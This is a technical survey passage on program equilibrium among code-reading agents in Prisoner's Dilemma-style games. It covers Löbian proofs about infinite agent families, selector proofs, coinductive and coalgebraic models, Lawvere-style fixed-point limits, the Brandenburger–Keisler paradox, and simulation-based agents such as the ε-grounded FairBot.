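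1. PA proves, for all i and j, p(i, j) ↔ □(¬□ⁱ⊥ → p(j, i+1)). This is ProcrastinationBot i's rule with ProcrastinationBot j as the opponent.
2. PA proves, for all i and j, □E → □p(j, i+1), because p(j, i+1) is an instance of E.
3. PA proves, for all i and j, □p(j, i+1) → □(¬□ⁱ⊥ → p(j, i+1)), because whatever PA proves, PA+i also proves.
4. PA proves □E → E, by chaining lines 2, 3 and 1.
5. PA proves E, by Löb's theorem.

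The level-by-level evaluation agrees: all members cooperate with one another at level 0, and therefore at every later level.

### A shared template acts like one agent

Kramár generalizes this example to families called InfiniTeamBots. All members share one template, a fully modalized formula about the opponent's actions towards other members and possibly towards fixed third parties. A member's number determines only which other members its rule mentions. For example, member 5 might consider how the opponent acts towards members 6 and 10, while member 6 considers how the opponent acts towards members 7 and 12.

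Replacing every reference to another member in the same template with a reference to the agent itself gives a single ordinary modal agent, InfiniTeamBot 0. Against any modal opponent, every member of the family acts as InfiniTeamBot 0 does.

The proof again applies Löb's theorem to a sentence about all the members. For a modal opponent X, let S be the sentence "for every i, member i treats X as InfiniTeamBot 0 does, and X treats member i as it treats InfiniTeamBot 0". If X's rule mentions third parties, S has to include them. Suppose PA proves S. The boxes in member i's rule then have the same values as those in InfiniTeamBot 0's rule, so member i and InfiniTeamBot 0 treat X alike. X responds only to what is provable about its opponents' actions, so it treats both alike. Hence PA proves □S → S, and by Löb's theorem it proves S.

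Suppose each member of the InfiniTeamBot family cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with the next member. Then InfiniTeamBot 0 is FairBot, and modal opponents cannot distinguish this infinite family from FairBot.

The restriction to modal opponents is necessary, because a non-modal program could read a member's number and cooperate only with even-numbered members. Barasz and colleagues describe a similar weakness in JustBot, an agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot behaves just like FairBot, so no modal agent can exploit it. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code defects against JustBot while JustBot cooperates.

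Kramár lists the ProcrastinationBots as an example of the template, but they fit it only if they all use the same theory. Against DefectBot, ProcrastinationBot N cooperates exactly when PA+N is inconsistent. It therefore defects, but proving this requires PA+(N+1). PrudentBot cooperates only if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot, so it defects against ProcrastinationBot 1. ProcrastinationBot 0 bases its choice on how PrudentBot treats ProcrastinationBot 1, so it defects against PrudentBot, which defects in return. If all the ProcrastinationBots used PA, they would act like FairBot, and PrudentBot would cooperate with each of them.

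### No common level at which everyone has settled

In a finite group with m boxes, all actions settle by level m. An infinite family may have no such level. One example extends the earlier line to infinitely many agents, where agent 1 is DefectBot and each later agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that the agent before it cooperates. Agent n starts defecting at level n − 1, so every agent eventually defects, but at every level all but finitely many still cooperate. PA+k proves that agents 1 to k+1 defect, but there is no k for which PA+k proves that all the agents defect.

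Each agent still settles individually, because its rule contains finitely many boxes and each box can change only once, from true to false. But the number of boxes no longer limits how many levels settling takes. In the endless line, every rule has only one box, and agent n's box changes at level n − 1.

This lack of a limit allows behaviour that no finite modal agent has. Let WaitCooperateBot K be the agent that ignores its opponent, defects at all levels before K and cooperates from level K onwards. Its rule is ¬□ᴷ⊥, so every WaitCooperateBot in fact cooperates. A finite modal agent whose rule has m boxes ends up treating all WaitCooperateBots with K above m alike. Before level K, WaitCooperateBot K acts like DefectBot, and against DefectBot the values of the agent's boxes stop changing by level m. If K is larger than m, the boxes therefore have the same values when WaitCooperateBot K switches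 to cooperation, whatever K is, and everything after the switch also happens in the same way.

Barasz and colleagues state a related limit. For each K, they define a slow version of FairBot called WaitFairBot. They report that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot when K is large enough, but they omit the proof because of its length.

EvenBot is an attempt to go beyond this limit. Kramár intends it to cooperate with X only if the first level at which X cooperates is even. It would cooperate with WaitCooperateBot 100 but not with WaitCooperateBot 101, and would keep distinguishing even K from odd K however large K became. By the argument above, no finite modal agent does this. Kramár warns that the code places conditions on X and does not yet exactly match its description. Depending on how one numbers the levels, EvenBot might also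 cooperate when the first level is odd rather than even.

The larger problem is that the published code, evaluated level by level, makes every member eventually cooperate with every opponent. Member N may defect at level 2N, but its last test lets it cooperate if member N+1 has cooperated at all levels so far. Member N+1 cooperates automatically at the first 2N+2 levels, so member N passes the test at level 2N+1 and cooperates from then on.

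A simpler family has the intended behaviour. Agent n follows this rule against X:

- If X cooperates at level n, cooperate.
- If X defects at level n but cooperates at level n+1, defect.
- If X defects at both levels, cooperate unless PA proves that agent n+2 defects against X.

The rule can mention individual levels because level n is the only level where □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true and □ⁿ⊥ is false. "X cooperates at level n" then means that PA does not prove "if □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ is true and □ⁿ⊥ is false, X defects".

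Against WaitCooperateBot 4, agent 4 cooperates. If PA proves only truths, it does not prove that agent 4 defects, so agent 2 cooperates, and agent 0 cooperates for the same reason. Against WaitCooperateBot 5, agent 4 defects and PA can prove it, so agent 2 provably defects, and so agent 0 defects. Against DefectBot, each agent defects exactly when PA proves that the agent two places later defects, so they all defect by Löb's theorem. Agent 0 is therefore a working EvenBot.

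Kramár leaves open whether some natural extension of the theory admits agents like EvenBot but excludes agents whose actions are hard to compute, such as CollatzBot, which is based on the Collatz problem in number theory.

### Each instance provable, or all of them at once

Every proof above uses the fact that a proof about all agents yields a proof about each one. The reverse can fail. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, distinguishes three claims about a formula F(n):

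- For each number n, PA proves F(n).
- PA proves "for all n, □F(n)", so it proves that every instance is provable.
- PA proves "for all n, F(n)".

Consistency is again the standard example. PA proves each instance of "n does not encode a PA proof of 0 = 1" but not the general statement. It does prove that every instance is provable. If n does not encode such a proof, a calculation shows this. If n does encode one, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, including the instance. Artemov gives a more informative argument, with a procedure that constructs, for any PA derivation, a PA proof that the derivation contains no contradiction.

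These differences can determine what agents do. Consider an endless chain in which agent n defects if n encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in a chosen theory, and otherwise cooperates exactly when PA proves that agent n+1 cooperates. Let the chosen theory be either PA or ZFC, the standard theory of sets, which is much stronger than PA. If both theories are consistent, no agent ever meets the condition for automatic defection. Yet the two chains act in opposite ways:

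| | Agents check for contradictions in PA | Agents check for contradictions in ZFC |
|---|---|---|
| PA proves of each n that it encodes no contradiction | yes | yes |
| PA proves that every such instance is provable | yes | no |
| PA proves that no n encodes a contradiction | no | no |
| Actions at every finite level | all cooperate | all cooperate |
| Actual outcome | all cooperate | all defect |

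With PA, let E be the sentence "for all n, if n encodes no contradiction, agent n cooperates". Suppose PA proves E. Since PA also proves that each instance of "n encodes no contradiction" is provable, every agent's successor provably cooperates, and so E holds. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E and therefore proves that each agent cooperates. But PA does not prove that all the agents cooperate, since it would then prove its own consistency.

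In the ZFC case, suppose PA proved that agent 0 cooperates. ZFC would prove this too, because it proves everything PA proves. Now suppose, working in ZFC, that some number m encodes a contradiction in ZFC. Agent m then defects, and PA can verify this by checking m. Agent m − 1 therefore cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, agent m − 2 only if PA proves its own inconsistency, and so on down to agent 0, which cooperates only if □ᵐ⊥ is true. But ZFC proves that PA's theorems are true, which rules out □ᵐ⊥ for every m. ZFC would thus prove that no such m exists and hence that ZFC is consistent, which is impossible by Gödel's theorem if ZFC is consistent. So PA does not prove that agent 0 cooperates. The same argument works for every other agent, because any contradiction has arbitrarily long proofs and so arbitrarily large codes. All the agents therefore defect, because none finds the proof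 it needs.

Level-by-level evaluation is always right for finite groups but wrong about the ZFC chain, because it uses the fact that no number encodes a contradiction, which PA cannot prove.

An agent that faces one opponent, or finitely many, only needs to prove the individual instances. But an outside agent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that the whole PA-checking chain cooperates will defect, even though every member cooperates. It would cooperate if it used PA+1 instead. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) gives the general rule for properties that a computation can check: PA proves that every instance is provable exactly when PA+1 proves the general statement.

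Artemov argues that a series of claims counts as proved in PA if PA verifies a procedure that produces a proof of each one, and that PA proves its own consistency in this sense. Gadsby takes no position on this interpretation. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) points out that such procedures add no new theorems to PA, so the interpretation makes no difference to an agent searching for a proof of a particular sentence.

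The gap also matters to an agent that has to approve its own successors. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) considers an agent that departs from a default action only if it has a proof that the alternative is at least as good. To approve a successor of the same design, the agent has to show that whatever the successor proves about its actions will be true. It can easily do this for any one candidate proof. If the proof is valid, the agent's theory proves the same conclusion, and if it is invalid, the agent can show that by checking it. But the agent needs the statement for all possible proofs, and by Löb's theorem its theory proves that statement only about conclusions it already proves.

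Adding the general statement as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with an agent that wants a button pressed but does not care when. It reasons that it can wait, because its successor will either press the button or have a proof that someone will press it later. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody presses the button. The ProcrastinationBots also form an endless chain of references to later members, but each acts at once, and the proof that they cooperate needs no axiom of self-trust.

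One partial remedy gives each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor, but an agent that starts with the seventh theory in the sequence can justify only seven successors in a row. A more promising remedy uses an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths. Each theory proves that the next is correct about claims of the form "for every time t, a checkable condition holds at t". An agent can then justify an unlimited series of successors, provided that what it needs to know about them has this form.

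## Coinduction and coalgebra for infinite systems of agents

The proofs about infinite families depend on one arithmetical formula that covers every member. Coinduction, a method computer scientists use for infinite systems, needs neither such a formula nor any theorem about provability. It describes a system by what an observer can see at each step and what is left to observe after that. It reverses ordinary induction, which starts from a first case and works upwards.

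Coinduction suits systems that have no first case. Suppose that agent 0 cooperates exactly when agent 1 does, agent 1 exactly when agent 2 does, and so on without end. We can't work out any agent's action before the next one's. Cutting the line short does not help, because the result then depends on the last agent. If agent 1,000 is a DefectBot, the thousand agents before it all defect, and if it is a CooperateBot, they all cooperate. The same is true if the line ends at agent 1,000,000, so longer finite lines never settle what the infinite one does. Lescanne (2018), in *Deconstruction of Infinite Extensive Games using Coinduction*, similarly criticises game theorists who analyse shortened versions of infinite games and apply the results to the originals.

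Coinduction also covers systems that arithmetic cannot describe. It requires only that each agent have a rule and a neighbour, so it can describe even an infinite line of agents whose rules are picked by coin flips.

### Least and greatest solutions

Lescanne introduces the idea with histories, which are records of the choices "left" and "right" in a game. A history is either empty or a choice followed by a history. Read inductively, this definition allows only histories built from the empty history in finitely many steps, so every history is finite. Read coinductively, it also allows infinite histories, because removing the first choice from an infinite history always leaves another history.

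The definition amounts to an equation, H = {empty} ∪ left·H ∪ right·H, where left·H is the set of histories made by putting "left" in front of a member of H. The set of finite histories satisfies it, and so does the set of all histories, finite and infinite. Other solutions lie in between, such as the finite histories plus the infinite ones that contain infinitely many lefts. The inductive reading of the definition takes the smallest solution, called the least fixed point, and the coinductive reading takes the largest, called the greatest fixed point.

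The same distinction applies to outcomes. For any set S of agents, let F(S) be the set of agents that would cooperate under their rules if exactly the members of S cooperated. An outcome is a set S with F(S) = S. On the copying line, agent n belongs to F(S) exactly when agent n+1 belongs to S, so the only solutions are the empty set (universal defection), which is the least, and the set of all agents (universal cooperation), which is the greatest.

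| Line of agents | Least solution | Greatest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Each copies the next | all defect | all cooperate |
| The same, but agent 1,000 is a CooperateBot | agents 0 to 1,000 cooperate, the rest defect | all cooperate |
| The same, but agent 1,000 is a DefectBot | all defect | agents 0 to 1,000 defect, the rest cooperate |
| Each does the opposite of the next | none | none |

If F is monotone, meaning that extra cooperation by others never makes an agent stop cooperating, then the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees a least and a greatest solution. F is not monotone for the last line in the table. That line has two outcomes, both of which alternate between cooperation and defection, but one starts with cooperation and the other with defection. Neither set of cooperators contains the other, so neither outcome is least or greatest.

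The theorem also provides a method of proof. If every member of S would cooperate given that the members of S do, then all of S cooperates in the greatest solution. To prove that everyone on the copying line cooperates in that solution, one assumes that they all cooperate and checks that each agent would then cooperate under its rule. The proof is valid for the greatest solution, even though it looks circular, but it gives no reason to think that the agents will act according to that solution.

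The rule gives no such reason, since universal defection satisfies it equally well. Running the programs doesn't give one either, because if each agent runs the next and waits for an answer, none ever acts. A designer could add a default action for agents that have waited too long. Defaulting to cooperation would produce the greatest solution, and defaulting to defection would produce the least.

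Proof search also determines what the agents do, but they don't always cooperate. By Löb's theorem, everyone cooperates if each agent cooperates exactly when it can prove that the next one will, and everyone defects if each agent defects exactly when it can prove that the next one will. Without the proof requirement, both rules are the same as the copying rule.

### Coalgebras and their behaviours

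A coalgebra is a set X of states with a function that gives, for each state, what an observer can see there and which states come next. The function goes from X to F(X), where F is a functor that turns a set X into the set F(X) of possible observations. For a line of agents where each one either plays C (cooperate) or D (defect) outright or copies another agent, F(X) is {C, D} + X, where + means "one or the other". The function sends CooperateBot to C, DefectBot to D, and a copying agent to the agent it copies.

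A final coalgebra contains every behaviour of a given form exactly once. More precisely, every coalgebra of that form has exactly one map into it that preserves observations and next states. For the copying agents, the elements of the final coalgebra are "copy k times, then cooperate" and "copy k times, then defect" for each k, together with "copy forever". An agent three places before a DefectBot maps to "copy three times, then defect", and every agent on the endless copying line maps to "copy forever".

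Every system of equations of this form therefore has a unique solution in the final coalgebra, even if it has infinitely many unknowns. This solution determines each agent's behaviour, but not always its action. To find the action, one follows the copying until some agent acts outright, and for "copy forever" this never happens. Assigning either C or D to that element is consistent with the copying rule, so there are still two solutions for what the agents do.

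The result is different if every agent shows an action before pointing to the next agent. The functor is then {C, D} × X, and the elements of its final coalgebra are the infinite sequences of C and D. The equation x = (C, x) has only one solution, the sequence CCCC…, because x appears only after a visible action. Equations with this property are called guarded. The copying rule is unguarded because it points to another agent without first showing an action.

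Bisimulation makes "the same behaviour" precise. A bisimulation is a relation between states such that related states produce the same observation and lead to states that are again related. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them, which for systems like these means that no sequence of observations separates them. On the endless copying line, relating every agent to every other gives a bisimulation, because each agent copies somebody and the agents they copy are again related. The same argument relates all of them to a single agent that copies itself, so every agent in the infinite population behaves like that one.

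But if agent 1,000 is a DefectBot, agents 0 and 1 are not bisimilar. Both defect, but an observer following the copying reaches the DefectBot after 1,000 steps from agent 0 and after 999 from agent 1. Bisimilarity therefore depends on how agents arrive at their actions as well as on the actions.

Bisimilarity ignores how a system is written. Lescanne gives two definitions of the alternating sequence left, right, left, right. One adds a single choice at a time, depending on whether a counter is even, and the other adds a left and a right together. The sequences are bisimilar, and in ordinary set theory they are equal. In Coq, the proof assistant that checks Lescanne's definitions and theorems, one can prove that they are bisimilar but cannot prove that they are equal. A theory that identifies bisimilar agents therefore cannot represent CliqueBot, which compares only the text of programs.

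### Infinite games

Coinduction already provides a theory of games in which players take turns and play may never end. Abramsky and Winschel (2018), in *Coalgebraic Analysis of Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Infinite Games without Discounting*, define a game tree as an element of a final coalgebra. Each node is either an end, with payoffs, or a player's turn to choose between two subgames. A strategy profile is the same tree with one choice marked at every turn.

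Their simplest example is the 0/1 game. Players A and B take turns to stop or continue, and whoever stops first gets 0 while the other gets 1. Two equations define the infinite tree:

G = (A's turn; stop: A gets 0 and B gets 1; continue: H)

H = (B's turn; stop: A gets 1 and B gets 0; continue: G)

The solution concept is subgame-perfect equilibrium, a strategy profile in which no player gains by changing strategy at any point of the tree, including points that play never reaches. Abramsky and Winschel combine an inductive condition with a coinductive one. The inductive condition, a least fixed point, requires the marked choices from a given point to lead to an end in finitely many steps. The coinductive condition, a greatest fixed point, requires this to hold from every point of the tree and each marked choice to give its player at least as high a payoff as the alternative.

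They then prove that "A always stops, B always continues" is such an equilibrium. On A's turn, stopping and continuing both give A 0, because if A continues, B also continues and A stops next time. On B's turn, stopping gives B 0 and continuing gives B 1, because A then stops. These two comparisons cover infinitely many turns. The general rule, which Abramsky and Winschel call predicate coinduction, is to expand the equations a few steps, leave the rest of the tree unknown, and check the property at the top. If it holds there for every unknown in the system, it holds throughout the tree.

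The same method applies to the dollar auction, in which two bidders take turns bidding for a prize and both pay their last bids, although only the higher bidder wins. In Abramsky and Winschel's version, a player who stops at stage n loses n, and the other gets r − n, where r is the value of the prize. They prove that the subgame-perfect equilibria are exactly the profiles in which one player always stops and the other always continues. This requires r > 1, because at r = 1 ties allow the players to exchange roles partway through the auction.

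Lescanne and Perrinel (2018), in *On the Rationality of Escalation*, use Coq to prove that these two profiles are equilibria. Earlier authors had limited the players' money, which makes the auction finite, and found only one equilibrium, in which both players always stop. In the infinite auction, that profile is not an equilibrium if the prize is worth more than one bid, because a player who expects the other to stop gains by bidding once more. Lescanne and Perrinel report that they had believed it was an equilibrium until they failed to prove it in Coq.

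To argue that escalation is rational, they imagine Alice in the middle of the auction. In one equilibrium, Alice continues and Bob stops at every turn from now on. In the other, Alice stops and Bob never does. Continuing is part of the first equilibrium, so Alice can rationally continue. Bob can reason the same way, and if both do so at every turn, the bidding never ends.

Abramsky and Winschel object that once both players have continued, both know they are not in any subgame-perfect equilibrium. They suggest a model that represents the players' beliefs explicitly. Their objection is a good one, because Lescanne and Perrinel show that each choice belongs to some equilibrium, but not that the endless series of choices does. Under Lescanne and Perrinel's definition, the series is not an equilibrium, because a game in which both players always continue never ends and so gives no payoffs.

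Lescanne and Perrinel defend this treatment of endless play by arguing that a player, modelled as a computer, could not compute a payoff from it. But escalation in the auction looks irrational because the losses grow without limit as play goes on, so leaving endless play out of the comparison makes their conclusion easier to reach. Infinite length alone also does not lead to escalation. In an endless version of the centipede game, where both players would gain by going on for a while, Lescanne and Perrinel found only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which both players always stop.

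Endless play also explains how Abramsky and Winschel do without discounting, the usual assumption that later payoffs count for less. They prove a one-deviation principle. If a profile reaches an end from every point, it is a subgame-perfect equilibrium exactly when no player can gain by changing a single choice. Textbook versions of the principle need discounting or something like it. To see why, suppose one player can stop at any stage for 0, or never stop and get 1. Changing one choice in the plan "always stop" gains nothing, because the player stops at the next stage anyway, but changing every choice gains 1.

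In Abramsky and Winschel's games this cannot happen, because endless play has no payoff and any play that ends contains only finitely many choices. Their equilibrium condition also applies to each choice separately, so the principle follows almost immediately. Their result therefore removes the need for discounting in games that have payoffs only when play ends, but not in games where endless play has a payoff.

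### Strategies that observe actions, not code

None of these players reads another's strategy. A strategy specifies a choice for each position, and a position records only past moves. Alice can respond to Bob's past decisions to continue, but not to the part of his program that determines whether he will continue next time. *A Compositional Treatment of Iterated Open Games* (2017) represents the infinite repetition of a game as a final coalgebra, but it does not let players read each other's code either, and it leaves coinductive reasoning tools to future work.

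A search of arXiv found no coalgebraic account of agents that read one another's code, but it did not cover forums, where much of the work on such agents appears. *A Compositional Coalgebraic Semantics for Strategic Games* (Blumensath and Winschel, 2017) was the nearest match. In that paper, a strategy is a coalgebra that takes a player's private state and an observation and returns an action and a new private state. The observations concern the previous round, such as what the other players did.

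One of Blumensath and Winschel's examples is tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last action. Two tit-for-tat players are a pair of copying agents with a delay of one round, so each round determines the next. The first round has no predecessor, so Blumensath and Winschel add an imaginary one before it. If both players cooperated in the imaginary round, they cooperate forever, and if both defected, they defect forever. The delay makes the outcome computable, but which of the two solutions occurs depends on the actions assigned to the imaginary round.

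To turn this into a model of code-reading agents, one might add the opponent's whole strategy to the observations. A strategy would then be a function whose inputs include strategies, so the set of strategies would have to contain functions defined on that same set. By Cantor's argument, it cannot contain all such functions.

### Why not every set of agents can be an agent

Suppose we describe each agent by the set of agents it cooperates with. No population can include a matching agent for every set of its members. Three agents form eight possible sets, so a population of three is too small. An infinite population also fails. If an agent Z cooperated with exactly those agents that do not cooperate with themselves, then Z would cooperate with itself exactly when it did not, which is a contradiction.

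Abramsky and Zvesper (2010), in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*, present a more general version due to the mathematician William Lawvere. Let V be the set of possible responses, and suppose that every way of assigning a response to each agent is some agent's policy. Then every function α from V to V has a fixed point:

1. Take the policy that responds to any agent X by applying α to X's response to itself.
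2. By assumption, some agent Z has this policy.
3. Z's response to Z is therefore α applied to Z's response to Z.

If the only responses are C and D, the function that swaps them has no fixed point, so no such population exists. For the same reason, the functor that takes a set X to the set of all its subsets has no final coalgebra. By a theorem of Joachim Lambek, the elements of a final coalgebra correspond one to one with the possible observations, so a final coalgebra for this functor would be such a population.

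Source code avoids the contradiction partly because a program can carry out only computable rules, and there are far more sets of programs than programs. But Z's rule looks computable, since Z can run X on X's own code and then do the opposite. Z is a valid program, but when it meets its own code, it starts a run of itself on itself, which starts another, and it never acts. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (2017) makes the same point about computable functions. No computable function that always gives an answer can cover all the others that do, but this obstacle disappears if functions may run forever.

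So a population that contains every program contains pairs with no outcome, and Duclaux and colleagues' halting assumption excludes Z. An agent similar to Z can instead use proof search, cooperating with X unless PA proves that X cooperates with itself. When this agent faces its own code, its rule becomes the earlier equation A ↔ ¬□A, so it cooperates with itself without contradiction.

Another option is to limit which sets of agents an agent may cooperate with. Abramsky and Zvesper use such limits to build models of belief, but the same constructions can describe populations of agents. If every agent cooperates with only finitely many agents, a final coalgebra exists, in which each agent is represented by the set of agents it cooperates with. DefectBot is the empty set, and an agent x that cooperates only with itself is the solution of x = {x}. Two agents that cooperate only with each other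 are bisimilar to x, so all three are the same element of the final coalgebra. The final coalgebra doesn't contain CooperateBot, because CooperateBot would have to cooperate with infinitely many agents.

A looser restriction allows exactly the closed sets in a suitable topology. An agent can then refuse to cooperate with X only if some observation of X to a finite depth already justifies the refusal. CooperateBot meets this condition because it never refuses anyone, but Z's set does not. However, these populations contain no programs. The sets are part of the agents' definition, and the construction gives no procedure by which an agent could decide whether X belongs to its set.

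### The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

A similar limit applies when players have beliefs about one another instead of access to code. In 2006 Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler published a paradox about the sentence "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." A player's assumption is their strongest belief, which implies all their others. Karimi (2018), in *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory*, explains the paradox by asking whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If she does, then what she takes Bob to assume is correct, so she does not believe it is wrong. If she does not, she takes the assumption to be correct, and its content is that she believes it is wrong.

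In Abramsky and Zvesper's formal version, each possible state of Ann's mind has a set of states of Bob's that she considers possible, and likewise for Bob. Ann believes a claim about Bob if it holds in every state she considers possible. She assumes it if, in addition, she considers possible every state in which it holds. A model is complete for a given language if, whenever the language can express a claim about one player and that claim holds in some state, the other player has a state in which they assume it.

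Let q(x) be the claim that Ann, in state x, considers possible some state of Bob in which he considers x possible. Let O be any operation on truth values.

1. Let p(x) be the claim O(q(x)).
2. If the model is complete for a rich enough language, Ann has a state x₀ in which she considers at least one state of Bob possible and believes that Bob assumes p.
3. In every state of Bob that Ann considers possible from x₀, Bob therefore considers possible exactly the states in which p holds.
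4. So q(x₀) is true exactly when p(x₀) is true.
5. Since p(x₀) is O(q(x₀)), q(x₀) is a fixed point of O.

If O is negation, there is no fixed point, so a model cannot be complete for a language that can express these claims.

The first four lines reduce the two-person argument to the one-person argument about Z. Going from Ann's state to Bob's and back gives a single relation on Ann's states, and q(x) is true when that relation connects x to itself. Abramsky and Zvesper extend this to any finite cycle of players, in which the first believes that the second believes, and so on, until the last assumes something about the first. Adding players therefore does not remove the limit. Karimi adds a version in the style of Yablo's paradox, with two infinite sequences of players, where each belief concerns only later players and none leads back to its holder.

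One solution is to forbid negation. Claims without negation give monotone operations, which always have fixed points by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, as the copying line does. Brandenburger and Keisler constructed a model that is complete for such claims.

Abramsky and Zvesper use final coalgebras to obtain complete models in which Ann's beliefs are a set of pairs, each consisting of a strategy for Bob and a description of Bob's own beliefs. The construction starts with beliefs about strategies, then adds beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. The resulting model is complete only for the sets that the construction permits. If these are the closed sets, the model is complete once all the finite depths are in place, but if they are the finite sets, it needs infinitely many more stages.

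Another way to avoid Lawvere's obstacle is to let agents respond with a probability p of cooperating. The counterpart of swapping C and D is then replacing p with 1 − p, which leaves 1/2 unchanged. Every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself has a fixed point, so Lawvere's argument no longer excludes a population that contains every continuous policy.

In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, Garrabrant (2017) asks whether such a population exists. Under a slightly stronger condition, it would contain a "true FairBot", whose probability of cooperating with any opponent equals the opponent's probability of cooperating with it. It would also contain an UnfairBot, which cooperates with probability one minus the opponent's. If agents could only play C or D, these two rules would contradict each other when FairBot met UnfairBot, but here both agents cooperate with probability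 1/2. When FairBot plays its own copy, it is again a copying agent, so every probability satisfies its rule.

*Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere* announces a proof that no topological space of agents contains every continuous policy in the required way, which would also rule out the stronger condition. But a true FairBot does not need such a space. Garrabrant notes that such a FairBot already exists among agents that consult a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs and randomises where a fixed answer would be contradictory.

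## Agents that simulate one another or consult a random oracle

Agents that run one another's code never act, because each run starts another. They can avoid this regress by searching for proofs instead, by stopping the runs at a random point, or by replacing the runs with queries to an oracle that sometimes answers at random.

### The ε-grounded FairBot

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that later papers call the ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without examining its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program with its own code as input and copies the resulting action.

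When two of these programs meet, each run starts another with probability 1 − ε. The chain of runs therefore ends with probability 1, after 1/ε runs on average. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one it started, so both agents always cooperate. Oesterheld likens the program to a tit-for-tat player that starts by cooperating.

Unlike the proof-based FairBot, this program sometimes cooperates with a defector. If ε is 0.1, DefectBot gets 5 a tenth of the time and 1 otherwise. It averages 1.4, which is still less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. With the payoffs used so far, no program can average more than 3 against an ε-grounded FairBot if ε is at most 1/3. If ε is larger, a program can exceed that average by defecting occasionally.

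### Why the runs multiply in larger groups

The obvious version for n players cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs all n − 1 opponents and cooperates if they all do. Each run starts (n − 1)(1 − ε) new runs on average. The process is certain to end only if this average is at most 1, so ε must be at least (n − 2)/(n − 1). This bound approaches 1 as n grows, so no fixed ε below 1 works for every n.

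| Players | New runs per run if ε = 0.1 | Chance that a run finishes if ε = 0.1 | Smallest ε that guarantees finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 100% | any ε above 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 11.1% | 1/2 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 10.0% | 8/9 |
| 1,000 | 899.1 | 10.0% | 998/999 |

With three players, a run cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise starts two more runs, both of which must finish for it to finish. The chance h that a run finishes therefore satisfies h = ε + (1 − ε)h², which has solutions 1 and ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that when ε is below 1/2, the chance of finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε). For ε = 0.1 that is 1/9, and 90% of the runs that finish cooperate immediately.

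Raising ε to the required level defeats the purpose, because in a group of ten, each agent would cooperate at least 8/9 of the time regardless of what the others did.

An agent can instead pick one opponent at random and copy its move, which keeps the average number of new runs below 1. Cooper and colleagues test this in a game where each cooperator gives every player 1, including itself, and each defector keeps 2 for itself. With three players, the group deters defection if ε is at most 1/3. The same calculation works for larger groups. In a very large group, each defection leads to about (1 − ε)/ε further defections on average, or about nine if ε is 0.1. Any one agent is unlikely to notice a particular defector, but a larger group has more agents that might.

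### A game in which one run is not enough

Copying a random opponent works there because retaliation hurts everyone, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper and colleagues give a three-player game in which this does matter. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing or transfer 3 from one of the other players to the other. The payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3, in that order, are:

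| Player 1's action | Players 2 and 3 cooperate | Only player 2 defects | Only player 3 defects | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6, 6, 6 | 3, 11, 3 | 3, 3, 11 | 0, 8, 8 |
| Move 3 from player 2 to player 3 | 6, 3, 9 | 3, 8, 6 | 3, 0, 14 | 0, 5, 11 |
| Move 3 from player 3 to player 2 | 6, 9, 3 | 3, 14, 0 | 3, 6, 8 | 0, 11, 5 |

If player 2 defects while everyone else carries on as before, player 2 gains 5. A transfer by player 1 and retaliation by player 3 each reduce player 2's payoff by 3, so it takes both to make defecting unprofitable.

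Suppose player 1 runs only player 2's program and sees it defect. Player 2 may have defected first, or it may be retaliating because it ran player 3's program and saw that defect. In the second case, a transfer from player 2 to player 3 would reward the original defector. Cooper and colleagues prove that no scheme of running one opponent at random solves this problem, so player 1 has to run both.

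### Putting all the programs on the same time step

Cooper and colleagues' repair lets an agent run every opponent without an explosion of runs. All programs receive the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each program then does the following:

1. Count the numbers that come before the first number below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, play an opening action.
3. Otherwise, run every player's program, including its own, on shortened copies of the sequence: one with the first T numbers removed, one with the first T − 1 removed, and so on up to one with only the first number removed.
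4. Treat the results as the rounds of a repeated game, and choose an action based on that history.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04, so T is 2. Programs that receive the sequence from 0.04 onwards count 0 and play their opening actions, which form round 1. Programs that receive it from 0.35 onwards count 1, so they respond to round 1 and produce round 2. The original programs respond to both rounds. Every simulated program has a smaller count than the program that simulates it, so no chain of simulations is longer than T.

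A simulated program cannot detect that it is in a simulation, because its sequence looks like any other. Similarly, players in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round do not know which round is the last. This uncertainty makes threats work. In the three-player game, player 1 can wait until someone defects and then take 3 from whoever defected first, while players 2 and 3 defect once anyone has. A defector gains 5 but then loses 6 unless the sequence ends at that round, so defecting lowers the defector's expected payoff if ε is below 1/6.

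The total number of runs is still enormous if each program repeats all the work. With three players and T = 9, each program would cause 262,143 runs. Only 27 of them are different, three for each earlier round, so a program that stores results needs only those 27. With a thousand players and ε = 0.1, the average is 9,000 different runs. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected running time is infinite without storage, and finite with it if the rules for choosing actions are quick to compute.

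### What shared randomness makes possible

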